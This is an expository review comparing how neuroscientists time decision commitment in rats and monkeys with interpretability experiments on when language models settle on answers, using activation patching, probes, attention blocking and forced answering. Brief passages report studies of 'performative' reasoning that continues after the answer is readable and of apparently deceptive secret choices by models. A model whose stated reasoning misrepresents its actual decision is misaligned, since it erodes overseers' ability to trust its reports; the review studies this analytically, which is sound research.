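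Before fast responses, the population state was closer to the state from which movements began, and it was moving faster. One single-trial analysis of this early activity explained more than 25% of the variance in reaction time. The early activity didn't predict which target the monkey would choose. After an error on the previous trial, both this activity and the later decision were slower. Once the checkerboard appeared, the choice signal grew faster when the evidence was strong and when the population started in a state associated with fast responses.

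So an experimenter can predict from an early state that a decision will be quick, before the animal has settled on a choice. A decoder trained only to separate left from right would miss this state, because it lies in directions that the two choices share.

The same brain area can also be in different states at commitment and at movement onset. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (2022) found that the state of motor cortex at commitment depended on how long the decision had taken, but that the trajectories converged on a small region of state space by the time the movement began. It would therefore be hard to infer much about the state at commitment from the state at movement onset.

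### Where the decision ends

Primary motor cortex showed the commitment first among the regions that Bondy and colleagues recorded, about 100 milliseconds ahead of the others on average. Part of this lead may come from the quality of the signal, so it doesn't establish that commitment starts there. A clearer signal passes the probability threshold sooner, and the regions where the signal was easiest to detect were also the earliest (the correlation was 0.93).

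The event could also begin in a region that the probes didn't reach. One candidate is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head toward a target. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded from it and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) at the same time. Two monkeys did the moving-dots task and looked at a target as soon as they had decided. Averaged over trials, activity in the two areas was similar. On single trials, LIP activity wandered up and down as accumulating evidence would, while the colliculus produced bursts. A large burst began about 150 milliseconds before each eye movement toward the recorded neurons' preferred target.

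Stine and colleagues suspected that the colliculus applies the bound to evidence that LIP accumulates. To test this, they injected the colliculus on one side of the brain with a small amount of a drug that silences neurons. If the colliculus helps apply the bound for leftward choices, silencing it should raise that bound. The monkey should then choose left less often and take longer when it does. Its choices should also follow the motion more closely, because they would rest on more evidence.

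All three effects appeared. Choices toward the affected side took 0.18 seconds longer on average, while eye movements that required no decision about the dots were delayed by only 0.05 seconds. In a fitted drift diffusion model, the bound for that side rose by 32% after the drug and by 7% after an injection of salt water. A shift in the evidence also contributed to the bias, but it couldn't explain why the choices followed the motion more closely.

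The neurons in LIP accumulated evidence for longer. Just before the decision ended, their firing rate averaged 26.4 spikes per second, up from 20.6 without the drug. Sudden increases in LIP activity, which normally came just before an eye movement, were as frequent as before but predicted its timing less well. The drug had mainly affected a step after LIP.

This is causal evidence that one area can represent the accumulating evidence while another helps to end the decision. Someone who recorded only from LIP would see its activity stop rising and might conclude that the bound was in LIP. But the monkeys could still decide after the injection, and Stine and colleagues expect that other areas also take part. They also doubt that the colliculus ends every kind of decision, since it mainly directs movements toward places in space.

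The rats' hidden commitment could come long before any movement, whereas the monkeys' large bursts led to movement almost immediately, so the two signals may not mark the same event. Luo and colleagues suggest that input from the midbrain could cause the change of neural mode in rats. In mice, such input reorganizes motor cortex when a sound cues the animal to move. Neither group recorded the rats' superior colliculus during the clicks task, so the origin of the rats' commitment signal is still unknown.

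## How can commitment be tested inside a single forward pass?

The evidence that rats commit to a choice was that clicks after a certain moment no longer affected it. A forward pass has no later clicks, because the whole prompt is present before layer 1, and the prompt and weights together determine every state that follows. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the pass as a deterministic causal model in which only the prompt comes from outside. Anyone with the weights and the prompt could work out the answer in advance, so in one sense the model is committed before it starts.

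A claim that a model commits at a particular layer needs to specify which changes can no longer alter its answer. For example, changes to the clicks might stop affecting the answer after layer 20, while changes to the last token's state could still affect it until layer 25. The Hard Decision Layer is measured in undisturbed runs, so it isn't a commitment layer in this sense.

### Two tests

Two prompts of the same length each list left and right clicks and end with the question of which side had more. One has more right clicks, the other more left clicks, and the rest of the text is identical. The model answers at the last token.

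In an *evidence swap*, the experimenter runs the right-click prompt and, from layer l upward, replaces the states at the click positions with those from the left-click prompt. The answer should become "left" if l is low, because information about the clicks hasn't yet reached the last token, but it stays "right" if l is high enough. Tokens between the clicks and the last token may have picked up information about the original clicks before layer l and can pass it on, so a stricter version replaces the states at every position except the last.

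A *push test* keeps the clicks the same and moves the last token's state toward "left" at layer l. The push has to be limited in size, because replacing the whole state after the last layer would always change the answer, since the output depends only on that state. With a limited push, there may be a layer after which pushes no longer flip the choice.

### A 32-layer example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one coordinate of the last token's state, x, measures how far "right" leads "left". Layers 11 to 20 read the clicks, and each adds 0.2 to x for the right-click prompt or subtracts 0.2 for the left-click prompt. Layers 21 to 32 each multiply x by 1.1 and don't read the clicks. The final x is the logit of "right" minus the logit of "left". Without a push, the right-click prompt gives an x of 2.0 after layer 20 and 6.3 at the end. The push subtracts 3 from x.

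| Change made after layer | x before the change | Final x after evidence swap | Final x after push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −6.3 | −3.1 |
| 14 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −3.1 |
| 16 | 1.2 | +1.3 | −3.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| 22 | 2.4 | +6.3 | −1.5 |
| 24 | 2.9 | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| 25 | 3.2 | +6.3 | +0.4 |
| 28 | 4.3 | +6.3 | +1.9 |

From layer 16 onward, swapping the evidence no longer changes the answer, but it still weakens the lead until layer 20, where the model stops reading the evidence. The push can flip the choice as late as layer 24, so the choice isn't yet fixed when the reading ends.

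The result of the push test depends on the size of the push. A push of 5 applied after layer 29 would still flip the choice, and a push larger than 6.3 would flip it after any layer. In real models, later layers might also overwrite an early push. The choice could then survive a push made before the model had processed any evidence, so the relevant layer is the last one at which the push works.

### How sensitive the answer is at each layer

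Running both tests at every layer takes many forward passes. A derivative gives a cheaper first look. Let m be the logit of "right" minus the logit of "left", let h_(l,p) be the state after layer l at position p, and let h_L be the last token's final state. The sensitivity is

g_(l,p) = ∂m/∂h_(l,p) = J_(l,p)ᵀ ∂m/∂h_L,

where J_(l,p) is the Jacobian of h_L with respect to h_(l,p). A small change δ in that state changes m by about g · δ. One backward pass through the network gives the sensitivity at every layer and position.

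At the click positions, the sensitivity falls to zero once no later layer attends to them. At the last token, the smallest push that could flip the choice is about |m| / ‖g‖ long. The residual stream grows with depth, so dividing this length by the length of the state makes layers comparable. In the example, g is 3.14 after layer 20 and 1.46 after layer 28, so the smallest pushes are 2.0 and 4.3, which equal x at those layers.

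The estimate is exact there because the example is linear. In a real model it is accurate only for small changes, and on the flat stretches that Janiak and colleagues found, it doesn't reveal a nearby jump. The derivative can help an experimenter choose which layers to test, but the tests are still necessary.

### When does the last token stop reading?

Several groups have blocked attention to measure when evidence reaches the last token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They prevented the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens over a window of layers, then measured how much the probability of the answer fell. The windows covered nine layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J.

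Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the probability by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about what was being asked therefore reached the last token before information about the subject, even when the sentence's word order changed.

Blocking attention is better at showing when information moves between tokens than when the model commits to an answer. It removes evidence, like silencing the clicks in an auditory decision task, whereas an evidence swap replaces it with evidence for the other answer, like playing clicks from the other side. The original answer may also remain the most probable one after its probability has fallen by 60%. And information from a blocked token can still reach the last token through another token.

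Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, closed that third route in five layers at a time. Their prompts placed a cue among unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. In one prompt, the speaker has a fishing rod and sees a bank, and the model must say whether this bank is a geographical feature. They stopped every token outside the cue from attending to it. In Gemma-2-9B-it, this reduced accuracy when applied to the early layers and had no effect from about halfway up. The logit lens began to separate correct from incorrect answers at almost the same depth, around layer 20. Lepori and colleagues call the layers before this a critical window, after which the model commits to an answer.

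They also use the window to explain mistakes. The tokens of the question may read the state at "bank" before that state reflects the fishing rod. Later layers can still correct that state, but too late to affect the answer. However, blocking five layers at a time could miss late reading if two groups of layers read the same cue, since either could make up for the other. Blocking all layers from l to the top would avoid this.

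The experiment closest to an evidence swap comes from Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. They asked three 32-layer models questions like "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in roughly the top third.

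By then, other tokens in the question might already have been carrying "Italy", but a second experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states of all the earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. Doing this in the top 30% of layers did not reduce accuracy on the capitals, so the last token must already have had most of the information needed to answer.

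They also froze the earlier tokens, so that every layer above a certain point read the states those tokens had at that point. On the capitals, freezing was harmless from about halfway up the layers, while replacing the states with random vectors became harmless only well above that. The last token was apparently still reading the earlier tokens after those tokens had finished their own useful processing.

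How late a model reads its input depends on the task. On sums of single digits, a model trained for mathematics tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced its accuracy to chance, whichever layer the skipping started from. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token matters in such sums. Every token also matters in a list of clicks, so a model that counts clicks may well read them into very late layers.

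Newer work also suggests that the depth at which a model finishes reading from the context varies with the task and the model. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) finds that two groups of layers in the second half of Qwen3-8B are necessary and sufficient for extracting a name from the text. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that Qwen-based models recall facts about a subject mainly through early attention layers rather than MLPs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports more generally that the later layers at one token have little effect on predictions at the tokens that follow.

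### Swapping the state that holds the answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues swapped the last-token state of Olmo 7B Instruct between prompts, and the swap became decisive at layer 24 of 32. This is equivalent to a strict evidence swap, although it looks like a push test. Suppose the answer is A in one prompt and B in the other. Putting B's last-token state into A's run leaves the model with B's state at the last position and A's states everywhere else. Running prompt B and replacing every position except the last would produce the same set of states, and therefore the same output. Olmo answered B, so after layer 24 the options listed at the earlier positions could no longer change the letter it chose.

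Later layers raised the new letter's score and did not undo the change. A single attention head in layer 24 accounted for the effect. When the other prompt labelled its options Q, Z, R and X, the swap became decisive only at layer 29. The same happened when numerals replaced the letters and the correct option kept its position. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 carries the position of the correct option and layer 29 the symbol to write. If so, Olmo selects an option about five layers before it selects a symbol. These results are averages over questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so the decisive layers may differ for individual questions.

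Wong and colleagues warn that experiments limited to the last token can miss a choice the model made earlier in the text. Their probes could already read the correct option at the line break after the last option, but patching the state there along the probes' directions hardly changed the answer. The same kind of patch had a large effect at the final token, just before the answer letter.

The line breaks still matter. When Wong and colleagues replaced the entire state at the line breaks after individual options, the patch restored between 70% and 102% of the original answer's score in seven of eight comparisons, and 18% in the eighth. Much of what the model uses at these positions must lie outside the directions that the probes found. If a patch along one direction fails to change a choice, that can't show the choice is settled, because a patch along another direction might still change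 it.

None of these experiments varies the size of a push at the last token from layer to layer, so the push test described above still needs to be done. It would need good controls, since any large enough disturbance can change an answer. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) offers a useful example. The researchers chose the layers using 128 questions and tested them on 512 others, swapped states in both directions, and compared each swap with a random disturbance of equal length.

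### Layers that seem to repair damage

A choice can survive a disturbance because later layers compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on unrelated prompts. When they did this to attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the original answer's score. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. Together these changes partly made up for the loss of layer 18's contribution.

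*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures *self-repair* for single attention heads. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The other 0.3 is self-repair. It appeared in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalization, because removing a head tends to shorten the state, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever is left.

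Self-repair can look like commitment. If a model gives the same answer after an experimenter removes a head, its choice is robust to that removal, but it may not have decided before that layer. A later layer, say layer 20, may have read the prompt again and rebuilt the answer. Combining the two tests would expose this. If the choice survives a push alone and an evidence swap alone, but not both together, later layers must have rebuilt it from the prompt when only the push was applied.

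Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. They gave four models true or false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the difference between the "True" and "False" scores. Other neurons further up opposed these core neurons all the time, in proportion to their signal. The contribution of such a neuron r follows

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

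Here λ is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 in an undisturbed run, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the core neurons have the values they would have for the opposite answer. The constant own_r doesn't depend on the core. If γ_r is negative, the neuron is a *counterweight*.

Suppose the core adds 3 to the correct answer's lead, a counterweight with own_r = 0 and γ_r = −1 subtracts 1, and everything else adds 2, giving a lead of 4. Removing the core signal also reduces the counterweight's contribution to zero, so the lead drops to 2. Because the lead falls by 2 instead of 3, it could look as if something had repaired a third of the damage, even though the counterweight followed the same rule throughout.

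Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at other strengths with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. That is far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but instead of removing a component, Ahmad and colleagues mostly moved the signal toward the opposite answer, which needn't shorten the state.

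The straight lines suggest that, at least for true-or-false questions, the opposing component is always active rather than switching on when something breaks. In a push test, later layers may therefore weaken every push by a certain proportion. A choice could then look safe at a layer because of this damping, even though a stronger push would still flip it.

### States that the model would never produce

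Setting a neuron to zero can be a very strong push rather than a neutral way to remove it. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2, and zero is twice as far from it as 1 is. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, setting the neuron to zero is λ = −2, and their straight-line rule holds only between −1 and 1.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention take a model outside its natural range of states. This is harmless if the departure has no effect on later layers, but pernicious if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the answer may then change as expected for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that these cases are hard to tell apart, since nobody knows in advance which interventions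 on a real network succeed for the right reason.

Researchers can at least check how unusual the states they alter become. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in an experiment on Gemma 3, the altered states kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and stayed within about 10% of their length, which was close to the variation between ordinary trials. The same interventions at the next token moved the state about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result.

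This check would miss that an evidence swap combines states from different real runs in a way that no single run could produce. No prompt can make the last token read right clicks up to layer 16 and left clicks after that, whereas a rat can hear clicks from the right and then from the left. The experimenter can reduce the mismatch by using prompts that differ in only one or two clicks. As a control, the experimenter can also swap in states from a prompt that has the same clicks in a different order. The correct answer is the same, so if the model's answer changes anyway, the mixture itself is disrupting the model.

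### A kernel over letters

A psychophysical kernel showed how much the clicks at each moment influenced a rat's choice. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) fitted a similar kernel to seven language models. The models saw one letter per turn of a conversation and had to judge which of two target letters was more frequent. A typical sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other. After every letter but the last, the experimenters filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply. The model then answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

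The kernel comes from the regression

y = b + Σ_i w_i x_i + error,

where y is the final score of one target letter minus that of the other. The number x_i is +1 if letter i is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 if it is neither. A model that counts correctly should give every position the same weight w_i.

When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most weight. The first letters had slightly more weight than those in the middle, which had hardly any. On average, the models gave the correct answer about as much probability as guessing would. Reasoning improved the answers and made the weights nearly uniform. In the reasoning texts that Xue and colleagues examined, the models typically went through the letters again and wrote down counts. When giving the final answer, they attended partly to those counts and only a little to the letters in the middle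 of the original sequence, even though those letters now had almost full weight.

Practice didn't improve the direct answers. Over ten games in one conversation, with feedback after each, the models became more confident and less accurate, and the last letter influenced their answers even more. None of the models uses more than 12 billion parameters per token, so the largest current models may do better.

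This kernel runs over token positions, so it shows which letters influenced the answer but not at which layer. It also doesn't locate an accumulator inside the model, and Xue and colleagues state that it isn't an estimate of one. A leaky running count would produce a kernel that favours late letters, but so would a last token that attends to the most recent letters and keeps no count. The shape also can't be compared directly with the rats' kernel, which fell to zero after the inferred commitment. The rats' kernel followed the evidence as it arrived, whereas a model that answers after the last letter can still attend to all the earlier ones.

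An experimenter could add the missing axis by combining the kernel with an evidence swap. After layer l, the states at every position except the last would come from a second, unrelated sequence x′, and the regression would include both sequences:

y = b + Σ_i w_i(l) x_i + Σ_i w′_i(l) x′_i + error.

If the swap comes before layer 1, only the second sequence can affect the answer. As l increases, the weight should move from the second sequence to the first, and the layer where it moves for letter i is where that letter's influence reaches the last token. The method would work when the model answers directly. When the model writes out its counts first, the counting is spread over hundreds of forward passes, and a swap in the last one would test only how the model reads the result.

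## When does a model settle on an answer that takes many tokens to reach?

When a model writes out its reasoning, it runs a separate forward pass for every token, so a layer number alone can't identify when it settles on an answer. Layer 25 of the first pass and layer 25 of the two-hundredth process different text, and the tokens the model writes between those passes can change its answer.

A model sometimes settles on an answer at a single token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracked how the likelihood of GPT-3.5's possible answers changed with each new token, and found individual tokens after which the likelihood of one answer jumped from low to high.

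Across tokens, a model receives evidence over time, like a rat hearing a series of clicks in a decision-making experiment. An experimenter can change the text at one point and let the model continue from there, which isn't possible across the layers of a single pass.

### Timing an answer in a fixed template

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". After every token, the researchers computed the log-odds

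δ = S(yes) − S(no),

where S(yes) is the logarithm of the total probability that the model would continue at once with an accepted wording of "yes". If the wordings of "yes" have a combined probability of 0.06 and those of "no" 0.02, δ is log 3, or about 1.1. No trained probe is involved. Three definitions follow:

- *Answer onset* is the first token at which a program can read the verdict from the text.
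- *Commitment time* is the earliest token before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that δ never switches sides afterwards. A δ of 2 gives the favoured answer 88% of the probability that the two share.
- *Lead* is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

Suppose δ is +2.5, −1.0, +0.5, +1.8, +2.6, +1.2 and +6.0 after the first seven tokens, and "yes" appears as the eighth. The commitment time is token 5, and the lead is 3 tokens. δ also passes the threshold at token 1, but that doesn't count because δ turns negative at token 2.

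The researchers ran four versions of the task, then repeated them with stricter control of the output format.

| Task | Mean lead in tokens | Mean lead in the stricter run |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same, with a reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 31.1 | 13.7 |

A few long leads raise these averages. In the first three tasks, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens. That is roughly the distance from the last digit of the total to the verdict, so in a typical run the preference may settle once the model has written the total. A lead of four tokens could begin after the model has written "even" or "odd", which nearly determines the verdict.

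In the comparison task, the model gave its verdict after about 37 tokens. In correct runs, it began to favour that verdict a median of 36 tokens earlier, so it usually did so almost from the first token.

δ predicts the model's answer whether or not that answer is correct. The model got 10 of its 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of these δ had stabilized on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before the verdict.

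Linear readouts recovered δ from the state at layer 21, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 when the training and test prompts had the same form. Readouts trained on the other forms and tested on the reworded prompt reached correlations of only 0.38 to 0.44. A probe used to follow a model's preference may therefore have to be retrained for each kind of prompt.

### Why a stable preference isn't yet a commitment

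Despite its name, the commitment time measures stabilization, because nobody tested whether changing the evidence after that point would change the verdict. Suppose the model has written a total of 24 and δ firmly favours "yes". If an experimenter changed the 24 to 25, the model might well answer "no". Restarting the model from that point without a change would show nothing, because it always chose the most probable token and would write the same text again.

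A simple rule for detecting the commitment time during a run failed on the parity tasks. It triggered once δ had a magnitude of at least 2 and had kept its sign for three tokens. This usually happened near the start of the text, and the favoured answer at that point matched the eventual one only 51% to 52% of the time. Rules tuned on earlier runs did much better in the stricter version, but most triggered only when the template was about two thirds full.

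The researchers also pushed the model's state at layer 24 along a direction that a readout had learned for δ. The largest push moved δ the intended way in 68% of cases, but by only 0.12 on average. It changed the sign of δ in 1.6% of cases and changed none of the written verdicts. Because δ was typically 2.6 away from zero, the push moved it less than a twentieth of the distance needed to change its sign, so this result doesn't show that the answers were fixed.

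### Reasoning that continues after the answer is readable

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much longer texts. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final letter from the first part of its reasoning. They compared three methods:

- *Forced answering* cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose a letter. Peixoto and colleagues did much the same when they removed the dots and made the monkey respond.
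- An *attention probe* learns which of the tokens so far to rely on and combines their states. Ordinary linear probes, which read one token's state, did little better than chance.
- A *monitor*, which is another language model, reads the text and judges whether it points to an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests knowledge, the first two methods were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a model keeps deliberating in its text even though its answer can already be read with high confidence.

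In 215 of 522 MMLU runs, the probe gave R1's final answer at least 90% confidence from start to finish. Steps containing reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realization were less than half as common in these runs as in the others, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. Their timing was less informative, because the probe's confidence shifted before them in some combinations of model and test and after them in others.

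A model can still change its answer after a probe has predicted one with high confidence. On a question about what a Python 3 statement prints, the probe's confidence in option B, which would have been right for Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38 the model began to reason about the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

Such reversals must be fairly rare on MMLU. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The remaining text was mostly unnecessary for the answer, but the result doesn't show whether different text in its place could have changed the answer.

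### The final answer or the next word?

A model often names several candidate answers in its reasoning before it picks one, and just before it names each candidate, its state has to contain the information needed to write that name. A probe for the final answer may therefore be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two with artificial puzzles that have several possible answers. They took the state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. They trained two probes on these states, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer.

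In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time, against 23% for guessing. The second was right 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 86% one token before, and 39% two tokens after. The probe could detect an artificial answer signal that Han and colleagues added to the states at a tenth of full strength, so it wasn't just too weak. The model might still have encoded its answer in some other way.

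Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. They used Qwen3-8B and a probe that could read every token so far. Both results can hold because the model, task and probe all differed, though it's unclear which difference mattered. The task seems a likely cause. As soon as it has read an MMLU question, a model may know the answer, but Llama did no better than chance on the puzzles when it had to answer without reasoning first.

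*Why2Speak* (2026) also found late decisions in models that choose between acting and abstaining. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes still predicted the decision no better than the text alone did. At the end, they scored 0.976, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That late score may simply reflect what the model has written by then, since the states may contain it.

### Changing the text before and after a boundary

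Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, came closer to the test that Luo and colleagues used on rats. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of the favoured answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in this probability the *commitment boundary*. In Gemma-4-26B, it often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

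Scalena and colleagues examined runs individually and found that in gpt-oss-20b the largest rise in the model's confidence in the correct answer was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is good evidence for an abrupt change in these runs. The comparison with the second largest rise matters because every rising curve has a largest step, so a largest step alone doesn't show an abrupt change. The Hard Decision Layer had the same problem. Some rise was also guaranteed here, because they kept only runs in which reasoning raised that confidence by at least 0.5.

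They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics by 1 to 5 and forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often its answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer was therefore fairly safe from light damage after the boundary, but heavier damage there still changed it in 28% of runs. The two columns also differ in how much undamaged text the model had. When the researchers changed text up to the boundary, they deleted all the later text, so the model had no undamaged conclusion to rely on. When they changed text after the boundary, they left all the earlier text intact.

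The boundary sentence may also contain the answer, in which case changing its numbers tests whether the model copies what it reads. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) suggests that this is a danger. On school-level maths problems, two Qwen2.5 models built up their answers gradually as they wrote. But when they read a finished solution, they relied mainly on the answer stated in it and largely ignored the steps.

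A closer counterpart to the rat experiment would insert a passage that argues for one specific alternative answer without stating it, then let the model continue writing instead of forcing a reply. The experimenter would insert the passage at several distances before and after the boundary, and could also push the model's state at those points. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that a model is easier to steer at tokens where it is more uncertain, so pushes should lose much of their effect once it has settled.

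### Are false answers an attractor?

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that when a model starts on a false answer, it falls into a basin of attraction that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Akarlar gave the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts and sampled 20 completions of each. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct completions and at least two false ones. One of these prompts was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", which the model completed sometimes with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with "Yangon", the former capital.

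Correct and false runs had identical output probabilities before the first sampled token because their prompts were identical. They differed clearly right after that token in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar interprets this as immediate commitment, but in the Myanmar example the first sampled token already begins the answer. After a run has produced "Yangon", it can keep to that answer without any attractor in the model's states, because the word is part of the input to every later pass.

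The main evidence comes from activation patching. Akarlar replaced the state at one layer in a correct run with the state from a false run of the same prompt, or the reverse, and let the model continue. Each combination of layer and direction had 24 trials, from eight prompts. Patching turned at most 87.5% of correct runs false (at layer 20) and at most 33.3% of false runs correct (at layer 24). Averaged over all 28 layers, it turned 68.5% of correct runs false and 16.0% of false runs correct.

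To interpret this difference, we need to know what the model does without a patch. When Akarlar resampled the prompts without one, only 10.4% of completions were correct. The other 89.6% were either false or fitted neither category, and Akarlar doesn't report how many were false. The published counts for all 27 prompts work out to 32% correct, 55% false and 13% neither. If 13% of the resampled completions in the patching experiment also fitted neither category, about 77% would be false.

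Suppose that a patch only makes the model draw a fresh completion. False runs would become correct 10% of the time, and correct runs would become false 77% of the time. This asymmetry is larger than the average one that Akarlar measured, and it arises without any basins, simply because the model usually gets these prompts wrong.

That comparison is too harsh if a patched run keeps its correct first token, because such a run should be more likely than a fresh sample to stay correct. Patching states from correct runs into other correct runs and counting how many turn false would settle this. Akarlar reports the equivalent control for false runs, but not this one.

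The peak of 87.5% is also unreliable. It was the highest result from 28 layers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 96%. Patching the same layer at the same step gave 58% to 67% in a second set of trials and 58.3% in a third.

Akarlar also found that patching more steps made false runs easier to correct, with the rate rising from 12.5% for one step to 33.3% for four. A deep basin would produce this pattern, but so could the additional content that four steps bring in from the correct run. The single-step rate at this layer also varied from 12.5% to 29.2% between sets of trials. None of the patching results show the model's state returning to an earlier path after a push, which would distinguish an attractor from a model that is merely likely to be wrong.

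The model's state at the end of the prompt predicted how often it would answer falsely, with a correlation of 0.78 across prompts. Most of this correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt. For example, the model usually answered falsely when asked about invented people and places. The correlation disappeared within that group, and within the prompts that contained a false premise. Among the 14 factual prompts it was 0.45, which could be chance with so few prompts. All runs of a prompt share this state, so it can't be used to predict which runs will give a false answer.

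### Reasoning as a switch between linear rules

Another way to look for a change during reasoning is to fit the rule by which the state moves, as Luo and colleagues did for rats. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, took the final-layer state at the end of each sentence, for about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next in eight models. They fitted a *switching linear dynamical system*,

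h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z) + noise.

Vᵀ reduces the state to 40 coordinates, and V turns the predicted change back into a full state. The hidden label z indicates which of four regimes the text is in. Each regime has its own matrix M_z, constant term b_z and noise. The model also learns how likely each regime is to follow another.

A model with four regimes predicted 68% of the variance in the next state on held-out texts, while a single linear rule for all sentences predicted 51%. So the way the state moves seems to change during the reasoning, although four regimes were a practical choice and the data may contain more.

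Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together. But their model wasn't trained to predict answers, and its 40 coordinates hold only about half of the variance. Two runs that differ only in their answer could differ mainly in the half that the model leaves out. A switch of regime could also reflect a change of writing style. An experimenter could test whether any switch marks a commitment by lining up runs at the switch and checking whether changes made to the text before it affect the answer but changes made after it don't.

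### Choices that exist only once they are written

A model's answer about what it decided earlier can mislead, as Shkolnikov (2026) shows in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When the models later had to reveal their choice, their answers were spread over the ten options.

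Every run had the same text up to that question, and therefore the same internal states, so no run could have contained a secret choice of its own before then. The differences arose only when the program sampled the final answer. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of inferring an earlier choice from a later report *deferred commitment*. The same mistake can make a model seem to change its mind. The model gave different answers when asked repeatedly about the secret choice, but this drift fell to practically zero when the prompt stated which option was the secret one.

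The argument doesn't rule out hidden choices in general. When a model has written different reasoning in two runs, its states also differ and could hold different choices. But the argument does affect how to interpret forced answering, which adds a request to the text and so creates a new state. Forced answering measures what the model would answer if it had to stop now. Scalena and colleagues tracked this quantity, and it is useful, but the model need not have stored that answer before the request.

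Once a choice is in the text, it strongly influences the model's later preference. When Shkolnikov let the program sample an option and left it in the conversation, the models' later preference matched that option in about 99% of cases.

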